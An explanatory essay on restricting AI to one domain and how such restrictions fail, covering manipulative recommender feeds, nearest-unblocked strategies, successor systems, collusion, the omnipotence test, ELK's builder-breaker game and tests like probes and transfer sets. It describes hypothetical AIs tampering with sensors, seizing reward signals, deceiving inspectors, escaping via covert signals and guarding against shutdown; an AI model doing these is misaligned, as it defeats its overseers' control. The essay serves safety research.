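If an untrained network needs 100 million tokens to reach a given level and one trained on mathematics needs 20 million, the saving is 80%. Testing a third network, trained first on some other orderly material, would show how much of that saving comes just from better starting weights.

For safety, the second subject should be something like predicting which requests a person will approve. The two domains are too close if the mathematician will come across enough text in its work to reach a dangerous level in the second. If that takes 20 million tokens, an invented figure, a system that sees only formal proofs might never reach that level, but one connected to a large company's email might.

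Researchers would have to repeat the test as the network got better at mathematics. If the saving grew steadily with mathematical skill, that would support Yudkowsky. If it stayed near zero beyond the level of the best human mathematicians, that would support Ngo. Hassid's mathematics-only networks would be a natural place to start, since the team tested how well those networks could program straight away but not how quickly they could learn to program.

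## How can an AI confined to one domain still do harm outside it?

Even a successfully restricted AI, with almost no skill outside its own subject, could do harm elsewhere, because events in one domain affect others. Critics have described five main ways this could happen. Most of them require only ordinary optimisation, meaning any process that keeps whatever scores well, rather than a system with aims of its own.

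### A goal inside the domain and means outside it

A social network might use a program to choose which posts its users see. The program's domain is posts and clicks, and its task is to get as many clicks as possible. It could raise its click count by interfering with the software that counts clicks, or by changing the users themselves. *Censoring out-of-domain representations* lists choosing posts among the tasks on which researchers might test the censoring method.

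Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out when a system can have a reason to change people. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An "instrumental control incentive" over something is a reason to influence it as a means to a higher score. The diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the thing in question, to the score. A feed has such a path:

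posts shown → user's opinions → clicks

For example, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so posts that stir up strong emotions could pay off later. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the feed opens with either a gardening post, which 30 per cent of users click on, or an infuriating post, which only 25 per cent click on. It then shows ten more posts. Calm users click on 30 per cent of these, and angry users on 40 per cent. The expected number of clicks per user is

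gardening post first: 0.30 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.30

infuriating post first: 0.25 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.25

The infuriating post wins, even though fewer people click on it, because it changes how they respond to everything else.

Everitt and colleagues would instead reward the feed for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The ten later posts then count at 30 per cent each in both cases, so the infuriating post scores 3.25 and the gardening post scores higher. This works only if the model's predictions leave out the influence of earlier posts, which its developers might achieve by training it on posts offered one at a time. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

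A content feed can change its users' preferences even when it has no incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a simulated feed with that incentive removed, though it could still earn users' loyalty through good service. Their preferences still drifted, but more slowly than when the feed had the incentive. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate feed causes more because it shows people the same topic more often. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore seems right to focus on the shifts themselves. It proposes that designers use a model of past user behaviour to estimate the shifts before release, and penalise any that fall outside a safe range. Somebody has to choose that range, which might be based on how users would have changed without the system.

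Real feeds can change opinions too. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement and moved an index of political opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between the parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably in part because people kept following the activists it had led them to. This may explain why an earlier experiment on Meta's platforms, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. The X experiment doesn't show that the algorithm gained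 engagement by changing opinions, which the incentive argument predicts.

A system can also influence its judges through what it writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers chose between pairs of posts, and training reinforced the winners. After training, Qwen's posts won 57.5 per cent of contests against those it wrote before. Its instructions were to stay truthful, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. Llama's posts also won more often after training, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. Training on approval can therefore reward falsehood, but it doesn't always.

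None of these systems needed a goal of its own to do harm. A feed can learn to provoke people because training reinforces whatever gets clicks. An AI that makes plans could deliberately choose the same methods, and might find less obvious ones.

### Bans and the nearest unblocked strategy

Developers who notice a harm often ban it. Suppose a feed picks posts to get clicks and that, per thousand views, posts about false cures get 90 clicks, hints that doctors are hiding a cure get 85, frightening stories about treatment get 80, and plain health news gets 40. If the company bans false cures, the feed switches to the hints and loses only five clicks per thousand views. The measured harm falls to zero, but readers may be almost as badly misled. If the company then bans the hints, the feed switches to the frightening stories.

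This is an example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, it arises because whatever made the banned plan score well is usually true of similar plans too. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behaviour probably scored highly to begin with, since the AI was attempting it.

Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. It begins by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Its programmers forbid this, so it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list. When they forbid all forced drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin. Each ban seems to work until the AI can think of more options. Eventually it becomes too capable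 for anyone to edit against its will, and it finds a way to alter people's brains directly.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must be searching for something, so that it can reach a similar result when its search is blocked. Second, the domain must be too complicated for anyone to list every plan similar to a banned one. In noughts and crosses, designers who forbid the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. Third, the builders must lack an exact definition of what they want. The builders of a chess program have one, because the rules determine which positions are wins.

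Social networks meet all three conditions. Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, described the result in a 2018 note included in documents released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). According to the company's research, people engage more with content as it gets closer to the limit of what is allowed, wherever that limit is, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. Moving the limit therefore only changes which content gets the most engagement. Facebook's answer was to show posts to fewer people the closer the posts came to the limit, so that nobody would gain by approaching it. This is a better remedy than another ban, but it only covers harms that the company's systems can detect.

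*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to harms that nobody measures. Its example is a content feed with four qualities its designers care about: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the community's well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four, but users have limited attention, so the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and no quality can fall below zero. The table shows the results if the feed then maximises the sum of only the qualities its designers measure.

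| Qualities in the objective | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Revenue and engagement quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same two and diversity | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |

Adding diversity to the objective is worthwhile because it raises the total, but well-being still falls to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the objective leaves out some qualities and the system settles at an optimum, every omitted quality ends up at its minimum.

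In their model, people can still end up better off if they regularly revise the objective as they see what is running short. This is more reassuring for a feed whose owners can change the ranking next week than for Arbital's happiness machine, where revisions also worked, but only until the AI could resist them.

Christiano questioned whether anyone would build such a machine. In a comment on the Arbital entry, he wrote that maximising something while ruling out bad solutions with improvised penalties "looks totally doomed", and he expected reasonable people to explore other designs. Yudkowsky doubted that other designs would avoid the problem, because he expected even systems that seek people's approval to maximise something over a wide range of options. Facebook's combination of rules and a feed that rewarded engagement was close to the design Christiano dismissed, so companies do build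 such systems when they can tolerate the failures.

Arbital recommends whitelisting instead. A feed that may show only health news from approved publishers can't show invented cures. It can still pick the most alarming approved story, so its builders have to choose categories that are narrow as well as safe.

An AI can cause harm this way without any aim beyond its assigned score, but something has to search for posts that score highly. People may do that searching instead of the ranking program, because those who want an audience will look for the most provocative post the rules allow.

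### A system that builds another system

Hubinger's objection to STEM AI was that a restriction on one system doesn't automatically apply to the systems it makes. He adds that every method for giving a trained model safe aims has trouble extending its guarantees to the models that model creates, but that the problem is particularly bad for STEM AI. One likely reason is that a successor could learn about the excluded subjects from new data as easily as any other model.

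The first system doesn't have to understand what it is making. Suppose the social network uses a narrow tool to design its ranking programs. The tool models neural network sizes and training speeds, but not people. It builds a hundred programs, tries each on a sample of users, and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. If one of them happens to get the most clicks by making users angry, the tool will select it while working correctly and staying within its domain.

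This version needs only selection by score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more alarming version, in which a narrow AI that is trying to preserve itself finds a way to create more capable versions of itself. That version requires the AI to have an aim beyond its task.

Hubinger's two remedies, preventing all optimisation inside the model or keeping it myopic, require developers to inspect what the model has built. A cruder precaution is to treat any program that can learn as a new system, and not run it until people have restricted and tested it. This would be a small burden if the task is to design a molecular tool, because the tool's controller can probably be a fixed routine. It is much harder to apply when the task is to improve learning algorithms, because the product is then the kind of program that poses the hazard.

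Building successors can also make a restriction stronger. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a general AI that has no goals and only answers questions could write training material in a single subject. Developers would choose a subject that doesn't teach persuasion or hacking, then train a narrow system on the material. This approach still depends on the general AI being safe.

### A correct answer that does harm

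An AI can stay in its domain, make no successors and give a correct answer that people then use to cause harm. For example, the same design for a tool that places single molecules might work equally well for making medicines or poisons. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal, Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Somebody could still use it to design a biological weapon or write propaganda tailored to a particular audience.

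A prediction can have effects as soon as it becomes public, whereas a design does nothing until somebody builds it, which gives people time to examine it. For example, a forecast that one candidate will win an election might persuade the other candidate's supporters to stay at home. This can happen without the system intending it. However, if its training rewards forecasts that come true after publication, the system could learn to favour forecasts that help to bring themselves about, which would be another case of using means outside the domain.

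Hubinger is concerned about a larger effect of the same kind, in which technology from a STEM AI could make it much easier for others to build advanced AI without making that AI any more likely to be safe. STEM AI couldn't help much with safety, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. He suggests directing STEM AI towards technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (reproducing a brain's workings in a computer), but he is quite unsure whether this is possible or would help.

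The usual safeguard is a check between the system and the world. Bengio and colleagues propose having a separate copy of Scientist AI estimate the probability that an answer will lead to harm and block the answer if that probability is too high. For forecasts, they would ask the AI what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or can't affect anything. This removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, though people might still act on its forecasts.

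Like Yudkowsky's safety questioners, such a checker has to know about more than the designer's domain. Bengio and colleagues also want it to be at least as capable as the system it checks. They don't think technical measures are enough, and they call for laws and international treaties.

### Several narrow systems together

Bengio and colleagues make a strong case that developers can be confident an AI won't escape human control by itself if it has no expert knowledge of subjects such as persuasion and hacking, even if it is superhuman in its own subject. But another system may have the skills it lacks.

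The concern is that AIs could collude. If two AIs can each achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to. Companies may deploy billions of AI agents, which would have many chances to find partners. Copies of a single system would be especially likely to cooperate if they share goals. Advanced systems might also cooperate more easily than people do, since they could communicate faster and perhaps inspect each other's workings.

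Collusion requires systems with goals that conflict with what people want. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires goals, intelligence (which includes knowledge), and the ability to act on the world. Making a system narrow limits its intelligence, but a group of narrow systems can regain much of what each lost by pooling their knowledge. They therefore consider an AI without goals the safest kind, safer than one that is merely narrow.

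However, systems can cause harm in combination without colluding. Suppose a chemistry system reports that it needs more laboratory time to finish a design. An office assistant looks up which manager approves such requests, and a writing system produces the most persuasive letter it can. The manager, who should have refused, agrees. Each system did an ordinary job in its own domain and none planned to manipulate anyone, but together they manipulated the manager. The chemistry system's builders had tried to prevent this by keeping it ignorant of people.

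*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for a network of specialised agents that can do what no member could do alone. It considers communication standards as important as the agents' own skills, because the specialists would remain isolated without them. If connecting agents remains costly, the network will have few links, and general ability will take longer to emerge.

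Coordination is also a skill, which *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models separately from skill at particular tasks. The paper shows how a team of complementary specialists can outperform every member, but it also reports that OpenAI researchers still find productive coordination difficult, even with thousands of agents working on open mathematical problems. Agents that train together easily end up working independently instead of dividing the labour. This difficulty makes it less likely that a group of narrow systems will become a capable whole by accident. It offers less protection when a company deliberately connects them, as in the letter case, where three steps in a fixed order were enough.

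Builders can restrict the links between systems. Monitoring which services a system calls on, as Drexler suggests, would help, since a chemistry system rarely needs a persuasive letter. In this example the request reached the writing system through an office assistant, so the monitor would have to follow the whole chain of requests.

### Which restrictions fail

Restrictions on knowledge and reasoning apply only within a single system, so they do little to prevent harm that develops after an output leaves it. Restrictions on action can do more, but only if they cover who receives the outputs, whether anyone runs them as programs, and which other systems can use them. A limit on the files and accounts a system can open doesn't cover what happens to its outputs.

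| Route | Restriction on action | Restriction on knowledge | Restriction on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means outside the domain | Can stop tampering with measurements, but not influence through permitted outputs | Helps, but feedback such as clicks can teach the system what works on people | Can stop deliberate plans, but not habits that training found by trial and error |
| Nearest unblocked strategy | Fails if it is a list of bans | Fails if related material gets past the filter | Fails if it bans particular thoughts and leaves similar ones |
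| Successor systems | Works if it covers building and running programs that learn | Fails if the successor can learn what its maker didn't know | Fails unless it also applies to the successor |
| Harmful correct answers | Fails if people carry out the harmful step | Fails if the task itself needs the dangerous knowledge | Fails, because the system need not think about how people will use the answer |
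| Several narrow systems | Works if it covers all the links between them | Fails if another system has the missing knowledge | Fails if no single system has to consider the whole plan |

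## How do critics search a proposed restriction for hidden failures?

Developers could check a new design against these five routes, but they would only find failures that somebody has already described. Alignment researchers have methods for finding new failures before anybody builds the system. Four of these methods need only a description of the design, and an invented example shows how much their results differ.

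Suppose a company wants a better catalyst for making ammonia. It plans to train an AI only on reaction data and molecular simulations, after filtering out everything about people. The AI will propose a catalyst, a robot will make and test it, and a gas sensor will measure how much ammonia it produces. The higher the reading, the higher the AI's score. Chemists will read each recipe before the robot starts, and they can shut the system down at any time. The company argues that the AI can't manipulate the chemists because it doesn't know that people exist.

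### The omnipotence test

In the omnipotence test, critics suppose that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome, and they work out what its program would then do. If it would do something terrible, they treat that as a bug, however unlikely the situation is. Yudkowsky explains the reasoning in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* with an example about rocket software. If NASA's engineers found that an alignment of four planets would make their code crash and the engines explode, they would fix the code even if they expected no such alignment for a hundred years, because the crash would show that the code handles some more general case wrongly.

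An AI can pass the test without using its new powers well, as long as it fails safely, for instance by noticing that something strange has happened and suspending itself. If a design relies on programmers to watch for unexpected gains in ability and press a pause button when they see one, its safety depends on no gain coming faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself pause whenever it gains an ability that nobody has approved.

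A critic runs the test by listing every point where the design is safe only because of something the AI doesn't know or can't do, then working out what the program would do without those limits. The company has stated one such limit, that the AI doesn't know about people. An all-powerful catalyst designer would know about them, and it would choose whatever gives the highest sensor readings. It might pump bottled ammonia past the sensor and get rid of anyone likely to turn off the pump.

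This exposes a second, unstated premise that the best way to raise the reading is to make a better catalyst. That premise could be false even if the AI never learns about people, because some other gas might also trigger the sensor. More filtering wouldn't help, so the company would have to change the score or limit how hard the AI pursues it.

The test is worse at finding failures that come from weakness. The catalyst designer might propose a recipe that releases a poisonous gas into the laboratory, because nobody taught it that people breathe. A critic imagining an all-knowing AI is unlikely to think of this. Garrabrant, in *Robustness to scale*, therefore considers systems that are less capable than their design assumes, as well as more capable. His example is an AI that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. If its predictions are perfect, it never does anything they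 would reject. But if they are slightly wrong, and the AI stacks many predicted people together, the errors can multiply until it pursues what looks like a random goal. He doesn't expect a weakened system to keep working, but its designers may be able to make it fail gracefully.

### Open-ended goals first

Yudkowsky advises people who want to build a Task AGI to start by listing the problems of a sovereign, an AI with open-ended aims, and then check which of them the more limited design removes. He isn't suggesting that anyone build a sovereign, which he thinks may be impossibly hard, but he thinks people confront many of the important problems only when they think about one. If they start with bounded tasks, they may dismiss a problem before checking that their design solves it. Someone who started with the catalyst designer would probably think of explosions and toxic waste, but might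 never wonder whether the system would have a reason to protect its power supply.

| Problem for an AI with open-ended goals | Does ignorance of people remove it from the catalyst designer? |
|---|---|
| Misunderstands what people value | No. Somebody still has to specify what makes a catalyst good and safe |
| Deceives the people who check its work | Mostly, unless the chemists' rejections teach it what they overlook |
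| Creates and deletes simulated people | Yes, for as long as it stays ignorant |
| Resists shutdown | Partly. It can't plan around the chemists, but it could treat a loss of power as a physical fault and guard against it |
| Gathers resources | No. More computing time would give it better simulations |
| Tampers with its own score | No. The gas sensor is a chemical device, so it falls within the permitted domain |
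| Builds a successor without its limits | No, but the robot accepts only recipes, so the AI has no way to run a program |

This method also reveals the problem with the sensor and shows which of the company's safeguards provides each benefit. The last row depends on a restriction on action, which would still hold if the filtering failed.

The poisonous gas doesn't appear in the table, because an AI that understood the whole world would know that people breathe. Starting from a sovereign reveals the problems a restriction leaves in place, but not those it creates. A critic can look for those by making a second list, of mistakes that a competent person would avoid only by knowing something the AI has never learned.

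### Hubinger's four questions

Hubinger assessed STEM AI and ten other proposals by asking the same four questions about each. Two concern outer alignment (whether the training objective is a good one) and inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues it). The other two concern *training competitiveness* (whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the proposal without losing that lead) and *performance competitiveness* (whether the finished system can do the jobs that people want advanced AI for). Hubinger included the last two because doing nothing would be quite safe but wouldn't stop anyone else from building something dangerous.

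The catalyst designer fails the outer alignment question because its objective is a high sensor reading, and the best way to get one may not involve ammonia. The omnipotence test gave a similar result. Nearly every objective fails when judged by its best possible result, since a system could always do better by taking control of its own score. The answer is still useful because it shows that the company will have to rely on something other than the objective for safety.

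Critics also ask about inner alignment, because training could produce either a model that aims to make ammonia or one that aims to raise the reading. The two behave identically during training unless some catalyst raises the reading by some means other than making ammonia. The model that aims to make ammonia would be safer, even though it isn't pursuing the objective the company gave it. An inner failure can therefore partly make up for an outer one, so a critic has to consider the answers about inner and outer alignment together.

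The company could try to use transparency tools to find out which model it has. When Hubinger discussed a different proposal that relies on these tools, he thought they might well catch a model that had learned a wrong but similar goal, but were unlikely to catch one that was actively trying to deceive its inspectors. The restriction helps here, because a model that doesn't know it has inspectors can't set out to fool them. The omnipotence test can't show this benefit, because it starts by giving the AI full knowledge of the inspectors.

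As for competitiveness, filtering adds little expense, but the AI would also lose whatever it might have learned from chemistry papers written for human readers. It couldn't discuss a request with the chemists or explain why a catalyst works. The company might accept these limitations for catalysts, since the robot can test the results.

None of the four questions prompts a critic to consider what other people might do with the finished catalyst. Hubinger raised a similar concern about STEM AI's inventions, but in his discussion of performance, where a critic working through the questions could easily miss it. The questions also give critics places to look but no method for finding the answers.

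### Proposal and counterexample

In *My research methodology*, Christiano says he alternates between thinking of a plausible way to align an AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it goes badly wrong. By "badly wrong" he means that the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to rule out the proposal, and so is a story in which the proposal can't compete with ordinary, unsafe methods. If he can't find a story, he fills in more details of the proposal, which makes it easier to attack.

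Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describe the method as a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the AI.
2. The breaker describes a case in which it might fail.
3. The builder describes what the AI should learn in that case.
4. The breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead.
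5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible, and may ask for more details in order to find a contradiction.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another case. Otherwise, the builder looks for another proposal.

The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted videos. Some plans would look fine on video even though they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The builder wants to be able to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there. The first proposal is to train it to answer such questions in easy cases, where people are sure of the truth, and hope that it will also be honest in hard cases. The breaker replies that the AI might learn to give the answer a person watching the video would give. In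 the easy cases that answer is always true, so the training would reward this AI as much as an honest one.

The builder then has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and record what really happened. An AI that only imitates the watchers would now get some answers wrong. But the breaker describes an AI that works out everything a very careful person could conclude from the video. This AI would do well in training and still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows.

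A breaker's case can be unlikely, but it must be logically consistent and physically possible, and the breaker must be able to add details on request. To win in the vault example, the breaker must also show that the AI understood the question, gave a clearly wrong answer, and knew the answer was wrong. Builders sometimes win the argument. Christiano once attacked a proposal by imagining an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in atomic detail. He then noticed that the simulation would have to include the computer running it, which is impossible. The proposal was safe only briefly, because a similar story about a less detailed but still alien model had no such contradiction.

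For the catalyst designer, the breaker might begin with the chemists' rejections. If the AI learns from them, it may come to write recipes whose dangers are hidden, even if it has never read anything about people. The builder responds by withholding the rejections. The breaker then describes a catalyst that gives off a gas the sensor registers as ammonia, so the builder adds a second sensor that works on a different principle. The breaker imagines a residue that spoils both sensors. A further experiment might not reveal this if it used the same sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* raises this difficulty about the center's own problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

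The builder might now suggest asking the AI whether the gas is really ammonia. The chemists would train it to answer by using cases they can check, so it might learn to predict what they would conclude instead of reporting the information it has. Worse for this design, the training would give the AI a model of how chemists reason, which would undo the restriction. Critics using the other methods could easily miss this problem, because they examine one fixed design and the problem appears only when somebody tries to improve it.

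The game doesn't measure how likely a failure is. The breaker can win with a residue that nobody has found, so the company might abandon a design that would have worked.

### A restricted AI that could pass

Yudkowsky proposed domaining and the behaviorist genie as well as the omnipotence test, although the test seems to rule out domain restriction. A restriction on knowledge works by keeping the AI ignorant, but a critic applying the test starts by assuming that the AI knows everything.

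Critics' search for hidden failures depends on a distinction in Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*. Directing an AI means giving it the right aims in a domain. Limiting it means that it doesn't think or act in domains where its builders haven't finished that work. Opposing it means trying to stop it from doing something it would do if it could. Suppose each kind of AI suddenly gets access to the internet. A directed AI uses it to do good. A limited AI leaves it alone because its builders haven't whitelisted that domain. The builders of an opposed AI have kept it off the network and inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and it goes online as soon as these measures fail.

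A safeguard that relies on opposition fails the test, but a limited AI can pass. A whitelist of permitted plans can also pass, because the AI takes no new option until its users add it to the list.

Yudkowsky's rule for limited AIs, "don't run the search", comes from the same reasoning. If an AI looks for a way onto the internet and finds nothing, its builders have been relying on their own ability to think of every way out. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives an example they might miss, in which an AI sends mobile phone signals by controlling its pattern of memory use. Builders can block the ways out they know of, but they can't be confident that there are no others, so they should design the AI never to look for one.

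The company could build the catalyst designer in two ways. Both versions have filtered training data, but the first learns from anything that reaches it, while the second works only with approved subjects and pauses when it meets anything else. If a technician connects the laboratory's email archive by mistake, the first begins to learn about the chemists, while the second stops and waits for approval. In the omnipotence test, critics would assume that both versions know everything about the chemists, but only the first would use that knowledge to make plans.

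By this standard, filtering belongs with the metal cage, as a second line of defence. Yudkowsky thinks such defences are worth having. Nuclear power plants have concrete containment buildings in case the core melts down, but operators don't plan to let it melt down and rely on the concrete. He thinks builders should likewise design an AI as if it will get internet access one day, and then keep it off the internet anyway.

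This makes Yudkowsky's two positions consistent, but he admits that nobody knows a general way to build the limited AI. Keeping the off-switch out of an AI's picture of the world is as hard as keeping the basement out, and he was unsure how dividing the world into domains could help. A company that can't solve this problem could still use filtering and a cage, but it would know that its design fails the test.

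### How much should a design have to survive?

Christiano found one version of the omnipotence test too ambitious. In a comment on Arbital's entry, he asked whether a system made of many parts should stay safe if one part became all-knowing and the others did not. He agreed that this would be nice to have, but he didn't expect large differences in power to arise without the AI systems noticing, and he thought designers could say fairly precisely how small the differences had to be. Someone replied that the AI should be able to detect when one part is getting too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. Another participant pointed out that Christiano had called the situation unlikely, not safe.

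Whether unlikeliness is good enough depends partly on how many unlikely things a design relies on. Suppose the catalyst designer is safe only if ten separate guesses about what it can't know or do are all correct. If each guess has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and they are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This is a good argument for removing as many such guesses as possible, but it is weaker against a design that relies on only one, especially if someone can measure the guessed quantity.

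Yudkowsky would accept some designs that carry a risk. In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that completed one decisive engineering task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. This is consistent with the omnipotence test if the test is meant to find flaws rather than to decide whether a system may be built. In *AI safety mindset*, he writes that fixing every exotic bug might be a poor use of resources for a word processor, but is appropriate for a space probe, a nuclear reactor or an advanced AI, because people can't wait for these to fail before fixing them.

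Garrabrant takes a milder position. He is very worried by proposals that don't seem robust to changes in capability, but he accepts that people may have to use such systems and be careful not to push them too far. He only asks that they realise they are doing so. One reader worried that someone with a promising but flawed idea might abandon it after reading his post, when people with more expertise could have repaired it. The reader advised publishing such ideas along with their known faults.

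In the contest ARC announced in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a proposal could win between $5,000 and $50,000 for partial progress. It had to survive every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one.

### Can evidence refute a failure story?

If a company runs the catalyst designer for a year without trouble, that is evidence about the AI as it was that year, but only weak evidence about a much more capable version. Critics may therefore not change their minds, which can make their criticism look immune to evidence. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* anticipates the complaint that such reasoning is too pessimistic and has lost touch with reality. It answers that an AI may behave well until it reaches some level of ability and then behave worse. In some cases the AI won't have planned this, so even inspecting its thoughts beforehand wouldn't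 reveal the problem.

Critics still need to be specific about the failures they predict. A commenter on the entry objected that researchers often hadn't modelled their predicted problems explicitly. For example, nobody had clearly described a level of ability at which an AI's poor understanding of self-reference would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would help show what exactly the problem was and that it mattered.

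Christiano's rules go some way towards meeting this demand, since a breaker has to supply details and loses if they contradict known facts. Experiments can settle some of those details. Without building the AI, for example, chemists can investigate whether any residue spoils both of the company's sensors. Christiano also expects experiments to measure how much computing power a safe version of a system needs compared with an unsafe one, since it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times as much. He thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight would come and that only practical work would matter, so he wanted researchers to do theoretical and practical work at the same time.

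*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people assume the worst for several distinct reasons and often confuse them. One reason, which a reader gives in the comments, is that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one. That is a good reason for critics to start with the worst case, but it doesn't make that case more likely.

### The limits of a critic's imagination

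No amount of argument will expose a failure that nobody thinks of. Yudkowsky tells a story about a builder who stores a password in a guarded machine. The builder has a correct mathematical proof that the program replies only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to a wrong one, but has never thought about how long the replies take. A cryptographer explains that the program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. An attacker who times enough replies can work out the password.

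Designers are often the worst people to search for such gaps. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical model of a general intelligence that seeks the highest possible reward signal, and imagined that its creators would control the signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Because Hutter had specified AIXI exactly, everyone could agree that Hay was right. Yudkowsky therefore wants designers to state their proposals precisely and submit them to outsiders, but he also expects designers to look hard for faults themselves.

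The omnipotence test reduces how much a critic has to imagine. The critic of the catalyst designer only had to notice that the program would rank a false high reading above an accurate low one, without finding a gas that fools the sensor or explaining how the AI would get it. But someone still has to think of the right kind of outcome, and critics with the same training may all overlook it. A laboratory safety officer, for example, would probably ask about poisonous fumes before an alignment researcher did.

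## How can a restriction be tested on a working model?

Once the company has trained its catalyst designer, it can supplement argument with tests. It can teach a copy of the model about people and measure how fast the copy learns, or look for information about the chemists in the model's internal state.

### Practising the unwanted subjects

In 2022 a commenter replying to *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* proposed a principle of minimal transfer. An AI learning to prove theorems, for example, should not also become able to learn to model human behaviour or predict biological interactions. To test for this, developers would prepare many small datasets, each related to an ability they don't want the AI to acquire. They would occasionally replace the usual training data with one of these sets and measure how quickly the model's loss, or prediction error, falls. The restriction is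 failing if the loss falls quickly or is low from the start. After each test, the developers would restore the weights they had saved beforehand. The commenter advised running the tests on isolated hardware so that the dangerous data can't leak into the main training.

The relearning test is similar, but developers usually run it on a finished model. They run transfer sets throughout training, so the results can show a restriction getting weaker.

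Suppose one of the company's transfer sets consists of requests for laboratory time and the manager's decisions on them. At three points in the catalyst designer's training, the company copies the model and trains the copy for 200 steps to predict these decisions. It does the same with an unrestricted model that is being trained on general text. The numbers are invented.

| Share of training completed | Restricted model's loss, before and after practice | Unrestricted model's loss, before and after practice |
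|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 6.0 → 5.8 | 5.2 → 4.4 |
| 50 per cent | 6.0 → 5.5 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| 100 per cent | 5.9 → 4.4 | 2.8 → 2.4 |

At the end of training, practice lowers the unrestricted model's loss by only 0.4, because the model already predicts the decisions well. Developers therefore have to consider the starting loss as well as how far it falls. The restricted model's starting loss has barely changed, so it would do about as badly on an exam as before. But practice now lowers its loss by 1.5, compared with 0.2 early in training. Learning about catalysts has helped the restricted model learn about managers much faster, although it is still far behind the unrestricted model.

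The commenter would not train a model to do well on this measure. Developers were supposed to control transfer by other means, such as a new architecture or training process, and use the datasets only to check whether that control had failed catastrophically. If they trained against the measure, the model might become slow to learn those particular datasets but still learn the same subjects quickly from other material, and the test would no longer reveal the problem.

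Another reader objected that the proposal takes the hard part for granted, because it starts from an AI that can already accomplish something decisive. The commenter replied that an AI with no transfer would just be a lookup table, and that the aim is as little transfer as the job allows. An AI that designs molecular machines would need much more transfer than a theorem prover would, but its developers would still not want its abilities to transfer to deceiving people or training other AIs. The proposal doesn't set a threshold for how much transfer is too much. Transfer sets also share a weakness with blacklists, because they cover only the subjects for which somebody has made a dataset.

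### Reading the internal state

A probe is a small program that learns to read a particular fact from a model's internal state. The company could record the catalyst designer's internal state while it writes recipes, some for a strict chemist and some for a lenient one, and train a probe to tell which chemist will read each recipe. With equal numbers of recipes for each chemist, guessing would be right half the time, so a probe that was right 90 per cent of the time on new recipes would suggest that the model has information about its readers. The company would first have to give both chemists the same mix of reactions, or the probe might only be recognising the chemistry.

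Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can test this with activation patching, one of the methods that *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reviews. They replace part of the internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another. If the model writes a riskier recipe when given the state from a run for the lenient chemist, the information probably affects its work.

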